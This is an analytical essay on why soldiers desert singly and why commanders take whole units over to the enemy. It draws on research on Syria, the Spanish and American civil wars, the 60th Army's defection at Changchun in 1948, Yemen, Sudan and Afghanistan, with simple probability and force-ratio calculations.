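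These profits depended on an officer keeping his post, so corruption gave him a reason to stay. It also let his soldiers buy a way out. The army normally kept conscripts away from their home towns, where relatives could help them disappear. One conscript's cousin in the Free Syrian Army told him to come to Hama, where the rebels could help him. He paid his officer 50,000 pounds to send him there instead of Daraa, and deserted. The bribe was two to five months' income for most people in the study, so this route was open mainly to soldiers whose families could raise the money. Another conscript bought five days' leave and never came back. A Special Forces officer paid to extend his medical leave and used the time to plan.

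In the formula, a bribe lowers p, the chance of capture, much more for the soldier who pays it than for his comrades. An officer can sell one soldier a week's leave and later claim he suspected nothing, but he would struggle to explain sending sixty men home on the same day. This is probably one reason corruption in Syria led to so many individual departures and so few collective ones.

The punishment that a deserter risked depended partly on what he could pay, since money could buy his release even after an arrest. A captain at a military airport near Damascus passed fuel to rebels in Hama province until the authorities found out and arrested him. After weeks in a cell, he accepted a security officer's offer to release him for money. A friend, also an officer, paid 250,000 pounds, more than six months of the air force colonel's salary, and the captain then defected.

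### From discontent to departure

Three academic papers try to explain these decisions, and each answers a different question.

*From disaffection to desertion* (2016), by Albrecht, Koehler and Ohl, examines why only some discontented soldiers act. It concludes that the people closest to a soldier persuade him to act on opinions he already holds. It also finds that what those people say matters more than whether he has close ties at all, and that being able to interpret information matters more than having it.

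The conscript on home leave from the start of this report and the conscript with a cousin in Hama illustrate the first refinement. Both had close relatives who knew about their plans, so a count of family ties would put them in the same category. But the first man's mother and brothers told him to return to the army, while the second man's cousin told him where to go and who would help. The second man's help also came from outside the barracks. A cousin among the rebels can get one soldier through a checkpoint, but the other men in the platoon would each need a contact of their own.

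*Going on the run* (2018), by Albrecht and Koehler, finds that moral grievances build up while a soldier serves, but fear for his own safety more often finally makes him leave. Both lower S in the formula. Grievance may lower it slowly for a year before an ambush or a dangerous new posting lowers it sharply in one night.

This finding seems to conflict with the reasons deserters gave for leaving, which Ohl and colleagues report were almost universally moral and ethical. Both can be true of a man who was ashamed for months of what his unit did and ran on the night he thought he would die. But people would usually rather tell a stranger about their conscience than their fear, so I am inclined to believe the interviewees who admitted to fear and to be a little more cautious about their moral reasons.

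Fear can also keep soldiers fighting. Ohl's dissertation, *The Soldier's Dilemma*, compares soldiers' behaviour during uprisings in Jordan, Iraq, Bahrain and Syria. It argues that a regime can coerce troops into fighting when it gives clear orders, monitors them and regularly punishes disobedience. A chapter on Syria, *The Crumbling of Armies in Contemporary Syria*, finds that threats of punishment had ambiguous effects there. Whether a soldier stays in his unit depends on whether he fears the army more than the war at the time.

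The remaining paper, Albrecht and Ohl's comparison of Bahrain, Yemen and Syria, treats an army as a chain of principals and agents. A principal gives a task to an agent who has his own interests and whom the principal cannot always watch. The ruler is the principal of his commanders, and they are the principals of their soldiers, so an army can fail at either link. In Syria the upper link mostly held because senior officers had a lot to lose, but the lower one weakened as conscripts and junior officers deserted.

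Together, the papers explain the Syrian pattern fairly well. Soldiers who disliked the war became frightened, heard from somebody they trusted that escape was possible, and left on their own. The officers who could have ordered whole battalions to defect were better off staying.

*The Political Economy of Defection from the Syrian Army*, a conference paper from the same research, treats deserting and joining the rebels as separate decisions. A soldier first decides whether to leave, and then whether to join the armed opposition or go abroad. About half of the interviewees fought for the opposition, which makes them individual defectors, though some did so partly because they had no other income. One low-ranking officer recalled that recruits to the Free Syrian Army earned $50 a month. Ohl and colleagues call this a reasonable sum for someone who had just given up his job, but their summary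 for Good Authority says the officer did not find it enough to live on. A conscript left the rebels after five months because of late pay, scarce ammunition and a corrupt commander.

### The people who could not be interviewed

The researchers interviewed only soldiers who had deserted successfully, not those still serving in Syria or those the army had caught and shot, so they cannot compare soldiers who left with those who stayed. If 80% of deserters distrusted their immediate superior, that could explain why they left, but distrust could be just as common among the soldiers who stayed.

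The interviews are likely to make confiding in comrades look safer than it was, because a soldier whose first confidant betrayed him would not have been there to be interviewed. The soldier who told fifteen comrades about a capital offence still reached Amman, so evidently none of them stopped him.

The same gap weakens Albrecht and Koehler's conclusion that safe havens do not explain individual decisions to desert. All of the Syrian interviewees had reached safety abroad. If thousands of others stayed in the army because they had no route to a border, interviews in Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey would not reveal it. In Spain, by contrast, McLauchlin found that soldiers from hill country, who had somewhere to hide, deserted more.

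The way interviewees were found may also have shaped the results. Snowball sampling finds deserters through other deserters and tends to miss loners, so it would make personal networks look important even if they were not. In Jordan, human rights organisations made some of the first introductions, and their contacts may be more likely than other deserters to have left for moral reasons.

The evidence on timing is stronger, because each deserter had first stayed in the army, often for a year or more after the protests began. The questionnaire covered what changed in the weeks before he left, any earlier attempts to leave, and why those had failed. Researchers can therefore compare each man with his earlier self without interviewing soldiers who remained loyal, but the comparison depends on his remembering accurately what he felt two or three years before.

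### The collapse of 2024

The army survived for more than nine years after these interviews, then collapsed in less than two weeks. Rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group, launched an offensive on 27 November 2024 and held most of Aleppo within days. On 4 December, Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers. The rebels took Hama the next day and entered Damascus on 8 December, when Assad fled to Russia.

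Most units appear to have dissolved. News reports described soldiers who took off their uniforms and left their vehicles by the road, and about 2,000 crossed into Iraq. Some withdrew on orders. The army announced that it was pulling its troops out of Hama, and on the last night commanders reportedly told officers that Assad's rule was over. Such reports rarely show whether a unit's men left before or after their officers. Either way, once the military police were running too, deserters had almost no chance of being caught, and soldiers who had stayed because they were afraid no longer had a reason to stay.

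Few units changed sides together. The clearest exception was in the south, where former rebels had settled with the government in 2018 and some had then served in its forces under their old leader, Ahmad al-Awda. In December 2024 they turned against the regime, and southern fighters were among the first to reach Damascus. Unlike Tlass or a colonel in logistics, al-Awda could offer the opposition a group of armed men who were used to following him.

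## How surveillance and trust inside a unit affect desertion

Patrols and checkpoints catch soldiers who have already left. An informer, a member of a unit who reports comrades' disloyal plans to the authorities, can stop a soldier before he goes. Informers also make everyone else afraid to suggest leaving. This fear does little to deter a soldier who plans to desert alone, because he doesn't have to tell anybody, but it makes it harder for two hundred men to leave together, because they have to discuss it first.

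Fear of talking also keeps soldiers from learning what the others think. Each may mistake the others' silence for loyalty, much as citizens under communism did in Kuran's account. An army with informers can therefore prevent a walkout without arresting anyone, so the number of plots it uncovers is a poor guide to how many it prevented.

### How armies watch their own soldiers

Informers who believe in the cause cost little. A government that needs more of them can pay, as Syria's did with cash and pay rises for reports on would-be deserters. Payment gives a would-be deserter more people to fear, because it is easier to tell whether a friend supports the government than whether he badly needs money. It probably also produces false reports, because informers can earn money by naming innocent men.

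A government can also mix groups that distrust each other, such as Sunnis and Alawis in Syria, in the same barracks. Their mistrust can keep soldiers quiet even where nobody is an informer. Soldiers in a less mixed unit have less to fear. One Syrian conscript told Ohl and colleagues that most of his unit were Sunnis, whom he could trust up to a point because they all supported the revolution.

Posting soldiers far from home mainly hinders the lone deserter, who has further to travel and no relatives nearby. In Spain, deserters from the hill country had families and friends who knew the ground and could hide them. *Can You Home Again?* (McLauchlin, 2011) argues that an army keeps its men partly by controlling their home towns. Distant postings can also hinder joint plans if the army sends men from every province to the same battalion, because they start out as strangers.

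Restricting leave removes the easiest way for one soldier to desert, since a soldier on leave has permission to be away and several days' head start. It does much less to stop a group, because the members would rarely all get leave at the same time. It may even help the group by keeping discontented men together in barracks with more time to talk.

Some governments hold a deserter's family responsible. The Soviet Union's Order No. 270 of August 1941 made the families of officers who deserted or surrendered liable to arrest. This threat can deter even a soldier who is certain he would escape. In the earlier example, escape was worth 20 to the soldier and staying was worth −10. If his family's punishment is worth −40 to him, the value of escape falls to −20, so he stays even if nobody is guarding the road. But the threat works only where the government can reach the family, which is another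 reason control of a soldier's home town matters.

Harming a loyal officer's family can also turn him against the regime. A Syrian general told Ohl and colleagues that regime forces had arrested and tortured his son. A senior intelligence official got the son released, and the general was offered money for what his son had suffered, but he later defected. The account doesn't explain why the regime arrested the son, so the arrest may have had nothing to do with the father's loyalty.

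### The arithmetic of informers

Suppose one comrade in ten would inform on a plotter, and each decides independently. A plotter who approaches one comrade has a 90% chance of avoiding betrayal. If he approaches three, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The table shows this chance for different numbers of comrades and shares of informers.

| Comrades he approaches | 1% would inform | 5% would inform | 10% would inform | 20% would inform |
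|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 15 | 86% | 46% | 21% | 4% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | almost nil |

Even if only one man in a hundred would inform, someone who needs the agreement of a hundred comrades will probably fail. He also has to approach more people than he hopes to recruit. If a third of those he asks would agree, he must ask about thirty to recruit ten. If one in ten would inform, his chance of asking thirty without being reported is about 4%.

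The soldier in the earlier example accepts a risk of capture of up to 25%, so he leaves if the patrols would catch him 20% of the time. Now suppose he first confides in a comrade who has a 10% chance of reporting him, and the army punishes a plan as severely as an attempt. His chance of getting away falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The risk of capture is now 28%, so he stays.

Telling a companion would be worthwhile only if it made the journey much safer. The risk on the road would have to fall from 20% to about 11% for the soldier to be as safe as if he had gone alone and told nobody. If he needs fifteen companions, no improvement on the road is enough, because even with no patrols he would face a 79% risk that at least one of them informs on him.

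These figures assume that informers are spread evenly. If 20% of the soldiers in half the companies would inform and none in the other half, the average is still 10%, but a plotter who approaches fifteen comrades has a 52% chance of avoiding betrayal, because he may be in a company without informers. A security service that wants to prevent conspiracies therefore does better to spread its informers across all companies than to concentrate them in some.

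The plotter can also choose whom to ask. If he has three close friends, each with only a 1% chance of informing, he can approach all three and be 97% safe. But if he then needs twelve more men and has to ask them at the usual risk, his chance drops to 27%, not much better than the 21% he would have had by asking fifteen comrades at random. Choosing carefully helps a small group of friends a great deal and a company very little. (The Syrian who told fifteen comrades of his plan chose only fellow Sunnis, so his odds were probably better than 21%.)

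A soldier can also lower the risk by first complaining about the food and seeing who joins in, which commits him to nothing. But this takes time, and a company at war keeps losing men to wounds and transfers. He also can't control whom his friends tell. If each of his three friends tells two others, nine people know, and he chose only three of them.

A plotter holds back according to how many informers he thinks there are. If he believes that 10% of his comrades would report him, he keeps as quiet as he would if that were true, even if only 2% would. Rumours of informers may therefore have much of the deterrent effect of real informers.

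Surveillance inside a unit suppresses joint plans far more than solitary desertion, because a soldier who tells nobody gives an informer little to report. Under surveillance, some soldiers who would have joined a walkout stay in barracks, and others leave alone. An army that recruits more informers could therefore see fewer mutinies but more solitary desertions.

Syria fits this description, and Ohl and colleagues attribute the absence of mutinies there partly to mistrust. But senior officers had reasons to stay that would have prevented unit defections even without informers. A better test would compare similar units with more and fewer informers, and count joint and solitary departures separately. Lyall and Zhukov's Soviet study comes closest, but it measured how many men went missing, not whether they left together.

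### Why trust keeps soldiers fighting

Soldiers who trust one another are often less likely to desert, though men in a company without informers could plan desertion freely. McLauchlin (2020) argues in *Desertion*, a book about the civil wars in Spain and Syria, that trust among comrades keeps soldiers fighting and mistrust pushes them to leave.

The argument depends on norms of cooperation, the shared expectation that everyone in the unit will do his part. Holding a trench is an assurance problem because even a soldier who wants to fight has good reason to run first if he expects the men on either side of him to run. In the formula, trust raises S, the value of staying.

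Soldiers learn little from each other's claims of commitment, because anyone can make them. They learn more from a costly signal, which is an action that an uncommitted person wouldn't think worthwhile. If the hardship of volunteering is worth −30 to anyone, and serving the cause is worth 50 to a believer and 10 to everyone else, only believers volunteer. A soldier who knows his comrades volunteered then knows they want to fight. Joining a party before the war or getting through hard training can also signal commitment.

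McLauchlin could test this in the Spanish Civil War because the Republic relied on volunteer militias at first and moved to conscription in 1937. He compared Republican battalions made up mainly of volunteers with those made up mainly of conscripts, and also looked at social ties and factional divisions among the men. Worsnop (2021), in a review of *Desertion*, writes that a volunteer serving with conscripts was more likely to desert than a conscript serving with volunteers.

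The company around a soldier seems to have mattered more than his own commitment, which alone would have made the volunteer more likely to stay. However, the army did not assign men to battalions at random, and conscript battalions may have had worse officers or more dangerous positions. A volunteer among conscripts may also have been unusual in some way, or may have been fighting for longer.

Worsnop raises a related objection. When the Republic turned its militias into a regular army, it let the men leave, and many did. Those who stayed were mostly committed, so their units may have held together because of that commitment rather than because the men trusted one another. In the British Battalion of the International Brigades, which fought for the Republic, Communist Party members were less likely to desert and more likely to be killed. That too could reflect their own convictions. The comparison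 between volunteers and conscripts is the best answer to this objection, because it shows a difference opposite to the one the soldiers' own commitment would predict.

Friendship does not have the same effect as a costly signal. Two men from the same village may trust each other completely and both want to go home. McLauchlin therefore expects social ties to help an army only when the soldiers also know that their comrades want to fight. Otherwise the ties may help them plan an escape. *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (2021) reports a similar result from a mathematical model of group behaviour. Social cohesion made cooperation less likely to survive, while cohesion based on commitment to a shared goal helped it survive. The model does not represent soldiers and shows only that such a difference is possible.

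### Union companies and their home towns

In the American Civil War, both armies raised many of their companies locally, so neighbours often served together. In *Cowards and Heroes*, Costa and Kahn (2001) used the records of 303 Union companies of roughly 100 men each. They measured how varied each company was in birthplace, occupation and age, and how long each soldier served before he deserted, went absent without leave or was arrested.

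Soldiers in less varied companies were less likely to do any of these things. A company's make-up also mattered more than ideology or morale. Costa and Kahn judged ideology by when a man enlisted, whether he volunteered, and how his home county had voted in Lincoln's election. They measured morale by Union victories and the share of the company that had died.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war*, their later book found that loyalty to the group counted twice as much as ideology in preventing desertion, and six times as much as the popularity of the unit's leaders. The article contrasts two companies. One, which had many neighbours and relatives from Worcester County, Massachusetts, saw heavy fighting and had no desertions. The other, from New York, mixed men from cities and farms, included labourers who had taken money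 to replace conscripts, and had a desertion rate of 16%.

The two companies also show why the result is hard to interpret. Men who took money to serve in someone else's place may have cared less about the war from the start. Costa and Kahn adjusted for many such differences, including whether a soldier had volunteered and the size of the city where he enlisted, but they could not adjust for every reason some towns sent close-knit companies to the war.

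Official discipline explains little of this loyalty. Civilians visited the camps at all hours, and soldiers were slow to obey officers they had known all their lives. But the men watched one another. They wrote home in uncensored letters about who had been brave and who had run, and a deserter's parents might hear of his desertion from the neighbours. Such surveillance works best among people who know each other well, whereas security service informers work by making people afraid to trust one another.

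The shame of deserting could last for years. Costa and Kahn's *Shame and Ostracism* follows Union deserters after the war, when they no longer faced legal punishment. They were more likely than other veterans to move to another state, and they moved farther, especially if they came from communities that had supported the war. The comparison group included men who had deserted and then returned to their companies, which makes it less likely that the deserters were just restless men who would have moved anyway.

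### When a whole company comes from the same place

Evidence from the Confederate army seems to contradict these results. In *Desertion as Localism* (1991), the sociologist Peter Bearman studied soldiers from North Carolina. As Parigi, State and colleagues (2013), in *A Community of Strangers*, summarise his findings, units whose men had enlisted from one region had more desertions than mixed units, other things being equal. (Costa and Kahn's working paper describes this result correctly in one place and backwards in another, by writing "heterogeneity" where it should have "homogeneity".)

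The timing explains much of the disagreement. In a blog post about the American Civil War, McLauchlin (2015) notes that the local units Bearman studied had fewer desertions than other units at the start of the war and more by the end. Groups of friends from the same town who fought together in 1861 were often deserting together by 1865.

Local ties seem to have passed on to soldiers whatever people at home thought of the war. In August 1863, an officer from South Carolina wrote that it was "no longer a reproach to be known as a deserter". As the war went on, families faced hardship and many soldiers' homes fell behind Union lines. Letters from home shamed some Union soldiers into staying, but Confederate families could write to ask their men to come home. In a company of neighbours, many men would have received such letters at about the same time. Bearman similarly explains desertion by the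 soldiers' attachment to their home districts, which survived inside the army and eventually outweighed their attachment to the Confederacy.

Soldiers from North Carolina's hill country were much more likely to desert than others, either because they had less stake in slavery or because they could hide more easily. If their companies were also more local, geography could explain part of the difference Bearman found between local and mixed companies. But geography alone doesn't explain why local companies had less desertion than mixed ones in 1861.

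The records are also poor. According to NCpedia's *Civil War Desertion*, an official estimate made soon after the war put North Carolina's deserters at 23,000, but a later count from service records suggests about 14,000. Clerks had the most trouble telling deserters from prisoners and stragglers at the end of the war, which is when the difference between local and mixed companies matters most.

Even if Bearman is right, these men were deserters who left together, not defecting units. They could leave together because they trusted one another; an informer among them would have made it too dangerous.

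### How classmates affected the choice of side

The studies of Civil War companies share a weakness. Neighbours joined up together, so they may have behaved alike because they had the same background rather than because they influenced each other. Guo, Jackson and Jia (2026), in *Peer influence on West Point cadets’ Civil War allegiances*, avoided much of this problem by studying officers who had trained at the US military academy. The mix of cadets from free and slave states changed from year to year for reasons close to chance, such as whether a congressman had nominated anyone and whether the nominee passed the entrance exam.

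Among the 388 graduates from slave states who fought in the war, 36% joined the Union. Having about five more classmates from free states, in a class of forty, raised their probability of doing so by 5.4 percentage points. Graduates from free states nearly all chose the Union, regardless of how many of their classmates came from free states.

The influence was stronger among officers who had stayed in the army after graduating, and among those who had fought alongside free-state classmates in the Mexican-American War of 1846 to 1848. It almost disappeared among men who owned slaves or came from places where slavery was common. Friendship could therefore sway an officer mainly when he was torn between the two sides.

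The study shows that comrades can change someone's allegiance in a decision that could get him killed, which is a reason to take the weaker evidence about companies more seriously. It can't show how trust affects a private in a trench, because these officers were choosing a side at the start of a war, mostly without troops to bring with them.

### Cohesion against control

Trust makes soldiers more willing to fight for one another, but it also makes planning an escape safer. Which effect matters more depends on what the soldiers want.

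| | Most of the company wants to fight | Most of the company wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Comrades trust one another | They stay, even under heavy losses | They may leave together |
| Comrades distrust one another | Some leave because they expect others to run | They leave one at a time, or stay because they are afraid |

The Massachusetts company belongs in the top left of the table, and North Carolina's local companies moved from the top left to the top right between 1861 and 1865. Most of the Syrian army that faced the uprising seems to belong in the bottom right. The volunteer among Spanish conscripts is close to the bottom left, although the others may really have wanted to go.

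A government that knew which companies were willing to fight could leave those alone and put informers in the others. But soldiers who want to leave hide it, and a company can change its mind during a war, as the North Carolinians did. Breaking up every close-knit company would have protected the army against joint desertion in 1865 but would have increased desertion in 1861.

McLauchlin's argument about coercion helps explain how surveillance can harm a willing company. The political scientist Wendy Pearlman explains in a note on his book that threats can deter soldiers who have tried to desert but are likely to provoke desertion among those who haven't. Suspicion based on a man's class or ethnic group is especially harmful, because he can't remove it by behaving well. If a loyal soldier expects to be denounced anyway, staying becomes more dangerous, and he may leave an army he would otherwise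 have fought for.

This suggests that informers do less damage when they report soldiers' actions than when they report what sort of people the soldiers are. Franco's Nationalists in the Spanish Civil War provide some support. They had fewer deserters than the Republicans, and they combined many willing volunteers with clear discipline and close surveillance from above, which evidently did not destroy cohesion. However, an army with so many volunteers might have had few deserters without any surveillance, and comparing the two sides can't separate the effects of volunteering and surveillance.

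Paying for reports tends to encourage desertion, because an informer who has seen no one try to leave can still earn something by naming a man from a suspect group. The FARC similarly drove members out by executing people over rumours.

A ruler may accept these losses. Suppose a company of 100 men has a 5% chance each year of walking out together, and informers would cut this to 1%. The informers would save the army an average of four men a year. If the suspicion they create drives out six more men individually each year, the army ends up smaller. But six men who leave on different nights can't seize a town or bring the enemy a company's weapons, so a ruler who fears a revolt more than a shortage of soldiers may still prefer to use informers.

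Informers in the ranks offer much less protection against a commander who wants his company to change sides than against a private who wants the same. The private has to approach his comrades one by one and risk betrayal each time, while the commander can keep the plan to a few trusted officers until he gives the order.

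## How a commander takes a unit to the other side

A commander needs to confide in only a few people because his organisation already passes on his decisions. A general with three divisions needs to persuade two or three division commanders, who then give orders to their regiments as usual. He has worked with these men for years and may have promoted them. If he doubts one of them, he can leave that man out of the plan and arrest him when the defection begins.

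The order also solves the soldiers' assurance problem. When it comes through the usual officers, each soldier can assume the others have heard it and will probably obey, since they obeyed yesterday's orders. A soldier who would join a walkout only after fifty others had left will follow an order he expects ninety others to obey.

Disobedience is now the riskier choice. Suppose that government troops have a 10% chance of stopping the unit as it crosses and punishing everyone in it. A soldier who refuses to cross has to get away from his own unit, which has a 30% chance of catching him. For a mildly loyal soldier, serving the government is worth 10, serving the rebels is worth −10, and capture is worth −100, as in the earlier examples.

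Crossing with the unit: 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 100 = −19

Refusing: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23

The soldier crosses with his unit, although he would rather have stayed with the government and would never have deserted to the rebels alone. A soldier who values government service at more than about 16 would try to get away, and if enough men feel that strongly, the commander's plan can fail.

The commander can make his soldiers more likely to follow him by preparing beforehand. He controls their food and pay, and much of what they hear about the war. He can post a doubtful battalion between two reliable ones, or tell the troops that they are moving to a new position and reveal the defection when they arrive.

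A commander can also bargain with the enemy for the whole unit. A general can offer a stretch of the front line and ask in return to keep his rank and his troops, whereas a lone deserter has only a rifle and perhaps some information to offer. Keeping the troops protects the general afterwards, because the new side would have less reason to honour its promises if he had no soldiers.

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups follow a similar logic. Officers want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to do what he expects the rest to do. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, for instance by announcing on national radio that they already hold power. In Singh's data on coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, those led by the most senior officers succeeded roughly twice as often as those from the lowest ranks.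 Generals can coordinate through meetings and normal orders, without having to seize something first as sergeants do. Part of the difference may also be that generals are better at judging when to try.

A defecting commander has an easier task than a coup plotter in one respect. He needs only his own troops to follow him, while the plotter has to convince units he doesn't command.

### The 60th Army at Changchun

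The Chinese Nationalists lost a whole army in one night in October 1948, during their civil war with the Communists. Communist forces had surrounded the Manchurian city of Changchun in late May, and for much of the siege they stopped civilians from leaving so that the population would use up the garrison's food. The Tech (2009) puts the civilian dead at 160,000 or more. Time's *CHINA*, a report from that autumn, said four supply planes a day barely kept the soldiers alive on half rations.

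A U.S. State Department telegram from June put the garrison's size at 40,000, while Time later put it at 100,000. The garrison included the New Seventh Army, which had American training and had fought in Burma, and the 60th Army, which came from Yunnan, a province nearly 3,000 kilometres away. The 60th's soldiers complained that the New Seventh got the better share of the airdrops.

The 60th also had an older grievance. Its commander, Zeng Zesheng, had risen under Long Yun, Yunnan's governor. In 1945, while the army was in Vietnam to accept the Japanese surrender, the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek removed Long from power, and the following year he sent the 60th to Manchuria.

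The Communists appealed to both the garrison's soldiers and its officers. Their loudspeakers called to the soldiers day and night, with lines such as "You were dragged into it at a rope's end". By mid-September about 13,700 men had crossed the lines, roughly 120 a day, but the garrison still held the city. To reach the officers, the Communists used other Yunnanese. Pan Shuoduan, who commanded the 60th's 184th Division, had changed sides in May 1946 and taken part of the division with him. Some of his officers now tried to win over their former colleagues.

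By Zeng's later account, he told two of his three division commanders in September that he meant to change sides, but kept the plan from the third, whom he considered loyal to Chiang. On 14 October the Communists took Jinzhou, a city to the south, which left the garrison with little hope of relief. The Nationalist government ordered it to break out. On 16 October Zeng sent an officer to the Communists with the Nationalists' military plans and had the third division commander detained. In the early hours of 17 October he took over all three divisions, with more than 26,000 men, to the Communists, although the third commander had never agreed to it. Nearly twice as many soldiers changed sides that night as had done so individually in almost four months.

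The 60th's change of sides was a unit defection, because most of its soldiers were obeying their officers and went on to fight for the Communists. Contemporary reports used other words. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *COMMUNISTS CLAIM CAPTURE OF MANCHURIAN CAPITAL* (1948), Communist radio said that the 60th had mutinied and fought the Seventh. Time wrote that the 60th had turned its guns on the Seventh and surrendered the city.

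The New Seventh's officers reached an agreement with the Communists, and the army surrendered within days. The garrison's commander, Zheng Dongguo, held out in the Central Bank, where Time described a last stand by a thousand loyal men under three days of point-blank shelling. According to later accounts, including Zheng's, his staff had already arranged to surrender, and much of the final shooting was for show. Subordinates may negotiate a surrender even if their commander refuses to.

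After Pan's men changed sides in 1946, Communist political officers studied one company and found that only two of its 139 soldiers felt any hostility towards Chiang Kai-shek. This finding is fairly believable, because the Communists had every reason to report that the soldiers hated him. In another company, officers had beaten 83 of the 84 men, all except an officer's relative. These men had followed their commander to the enemy without sharing the enemy's politics, and many disliked their officers.

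Soldiers who follow a commander to the other side can also follow one back. The Communists at first let defecting units keep their officers and organisation, and fed them better than regular Communist troops. They called Pan's force an army, although it had less than half the men of a division. Another general, Hao Pengju, brought his troops over in January 1946 and returned to the Nationalists a year later. The Communists destroyed his force within 12 days. Part of Pan's force also turned against the Communists during a retreat in 1946.

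By 1948 the Chinese Communists were more careful. They kept the 60th Army together, renamed it the 50th, and left its commander, Zeng Zesheng, in charge, but they sent in political officers. At mass meetings, soldiers described what landlords and their own officers had done to them. Officers had to write autobiographies confessing everything they had done against the people, even the theft of a melon.

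### Yemen in 2011 and Sudan in 2024

Yemen's First Armoured Division changed sides without leaving its base. On 18 March 2011, gunmen killed about 50 protesters in the capital, Sana'a. Three days later the division's commander, Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, announced that his troops would protect the protesters, whose camp was close to his headquarters. Several other commanders declared their support for the protests the same day.

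Ali Mohsen had personal reasons to turn against President Saleh, who seemed to be preparing his son Ahmed, commander of the better-equipped Republican Guard, to succeed him. Ali Mohsen may also have feared for his life. According to a leaked American cable from 2010, Saudi pilots had nearly bombed his headquarters because the Yemeni government had given them its location as a rebel target.

The Republican Guard stayed with Saleh and fought Ali Mohsen's troops several times before Saleh signed the Gulf states' deal in November. In December 2012, his successor ordered both formations to be broken up.

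In Sudan, Abu Aqla Keikal changed sides twice in little more than a year. He led the Sudan Shield Forces, a militia from Gezira state, south of the capital. In 2023 he joined the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary organisation at war with the Sudanese army. The RSF made him governor of Gezira after capturing much of the state. On 20 October 2024 he defected to the army with his fighters.

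The RSF took revenge on villages in eastern Gezira, where Keikal drew his support. Local activists counted at least 124 dead in the village of al-Sireha alone, and more than 100,000 people fled the area. Keikal's men then helped the army retake Wad Madani, the state capital, in January 2025. Human Rights Watch reported that they attacked the village of Tayba that month and killed at least 26 people.

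A unit that defects with its weapons is hard to punish, so the side it left may punish people who are easier to reach. In the formula, the soldiers' risk of capture falls, but the harm to their families may rise. A commander who recruited his men locally has to consider that before he defects. Keikal's fighters came largely from the area that the RSF attacked.

### Where surrender ends and defection begins

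Many Afghan government commanders made deals with the Taliban in 2021, and most of these deals were surrenders. In May, The New York Times reported on seven outposts in Laghman province that were short of food and ammunition. The Taliban surrounded them and sent village elders to negotiate. About 120 soldiers and police officers handed over their weapons and received safe passage to the provincial government's headquarters, remaining on the government's side.

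The Taliban made similar offers across the country that summer, first to outposts and then to whole districts and cities. Soldiers who accepted usually went home. Their commanders had bargained for them as a group, as Zeng did for the 60th Army, and their orders removed the same doubts about what everyone else would do. But few of these units fought for the Taliban under their old officers.

The deals still had some of the effects of unit defection. The Taliban gained weapons and territory, and each deal made the next commander less sure that neighbouring units would fight. Soldiers who expect to be cut off have little reason to hold out. The Afghan army's collapse shows that a government can lose a war through negotiated surrenders even if hardly any of its troops change sides.

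### Why commanders do it

A commander may switch sides because he expects his own to lose. Zeng's soldiers were starving, and Keikal left the RSF soon after the army had won important ground near Gezira. In Sabine Otto's article *The Grass Is Always Greener?* (2018), armed groups decide whether to switch sides by comparing what their present allies offer with what they could get elsewhere. A losing ally has less to offer, but a commander who waits until defeat is certain weakens his bargaining position with the other side.

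Local enemies can matter more than the war's main cause. In *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars* (2014), Lee Seymour studied Sudan's earlier wars and found that factions often changed sides because of local rivalries and patronage. Commanders looked for a sponsor when a neighbour had government weapons, or for a new one when their own stopped paying. This account fits Keikal's career well, and also fits Ali Mohsen, whose main rival was the president's son. It explains less about the 60th Army, which had little to gain locally in a city so far from home.

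Hundman and Parkinson look instead at officers' ties outside the chain of command. In October 1884, during a war with France, China's imperial court ordered Liu Ming-ch'uan, its commander on Taiwan, to retake the port of Keelung. Liu refused because he didn't have enough troops to both attack Keelung and protect Taipei. The emperor raised the matter at least 24 times in the next six months and called him faint-hearted. Liu had learned to fight in a home-town militia and then in the semi-official Huai Army, whose former leader was now one of the most powerful men in China. Hundman and Parkinson argue that this background gave Liu confidence in his own judgment and a patron who might protect him.

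The order to break out of Changchun put Zeng in a similar position, because it would have sent his Yunnanese soldiers to die for a leader who had deposed their governor. But Liu never thought of joining the French. He argued his case to the court and even asked it to punish him. Outside ties can explain why an officer refuses an order, but to change sides he also needs an offer from the enemy, which Zeng received through fellow Yunnanese.

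Hundman and Parkinson also suggest that collective action led by senior officers may be a series of choices rather than a single decision. Zeng prepared for several weeks. He could have turned back after speaking to his two colleagues in September, and either of them could have reported him. Once his envoy gave the Nationalist plans to the Communists, it was too late to stop.

Officers can also use such ties to give orders that the formal hierarchy would never approve. In 1976, during Lebanon's civil war, Palestinian fighters stole a sports car from Dany Chamoun, an enemy militia leader. Yasir Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization, ordered its return. An officer in the organisation's security service thought returning it was dishonourable, so he phoned his brother, who had the car, and told him to burn it. The brother did so, although the officer had no authority over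 him.

### What an army loses

Suppose a government has 100 soldiers and the rebels have 60. If ten government soldiers go home, the government has 90 against 60, or 1.5 to 1. If the ten join the rebels instead, it has 90 against 70, or about 1.3 to 1. About 23 soldiers would have to go home to lower the ratio as much as ten joining the rebels would.

The difference can be larger in battle. In a simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, every soldier can fire at any enemy, and all are equally good shots. If they fight until one side is wiped out, the number of survivors on the larger side is the square root of the difference between the squares of the two starting numbers.

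| | Government | Rebels | Ratio | Government survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 100 | 60 | 1.7 to 1 | 80 |
| Ten go home | 90 | 60 | 1.5 to 1 | 67 |
| Ten join the rebels | 90 | 70 | 1.3 to 1 | 57 |

Real armies rarely fight to the last man, and new arrivals may not fight well for a side they have just joined. If only half of the ten defectors are useful to the rebels, the ratio is 90 to 65, or about 1.4 to 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the ten men cross separately or under a sergeant, so it measures the damage from defection in general. A unit does extra damage because of its position and what it brings with it.

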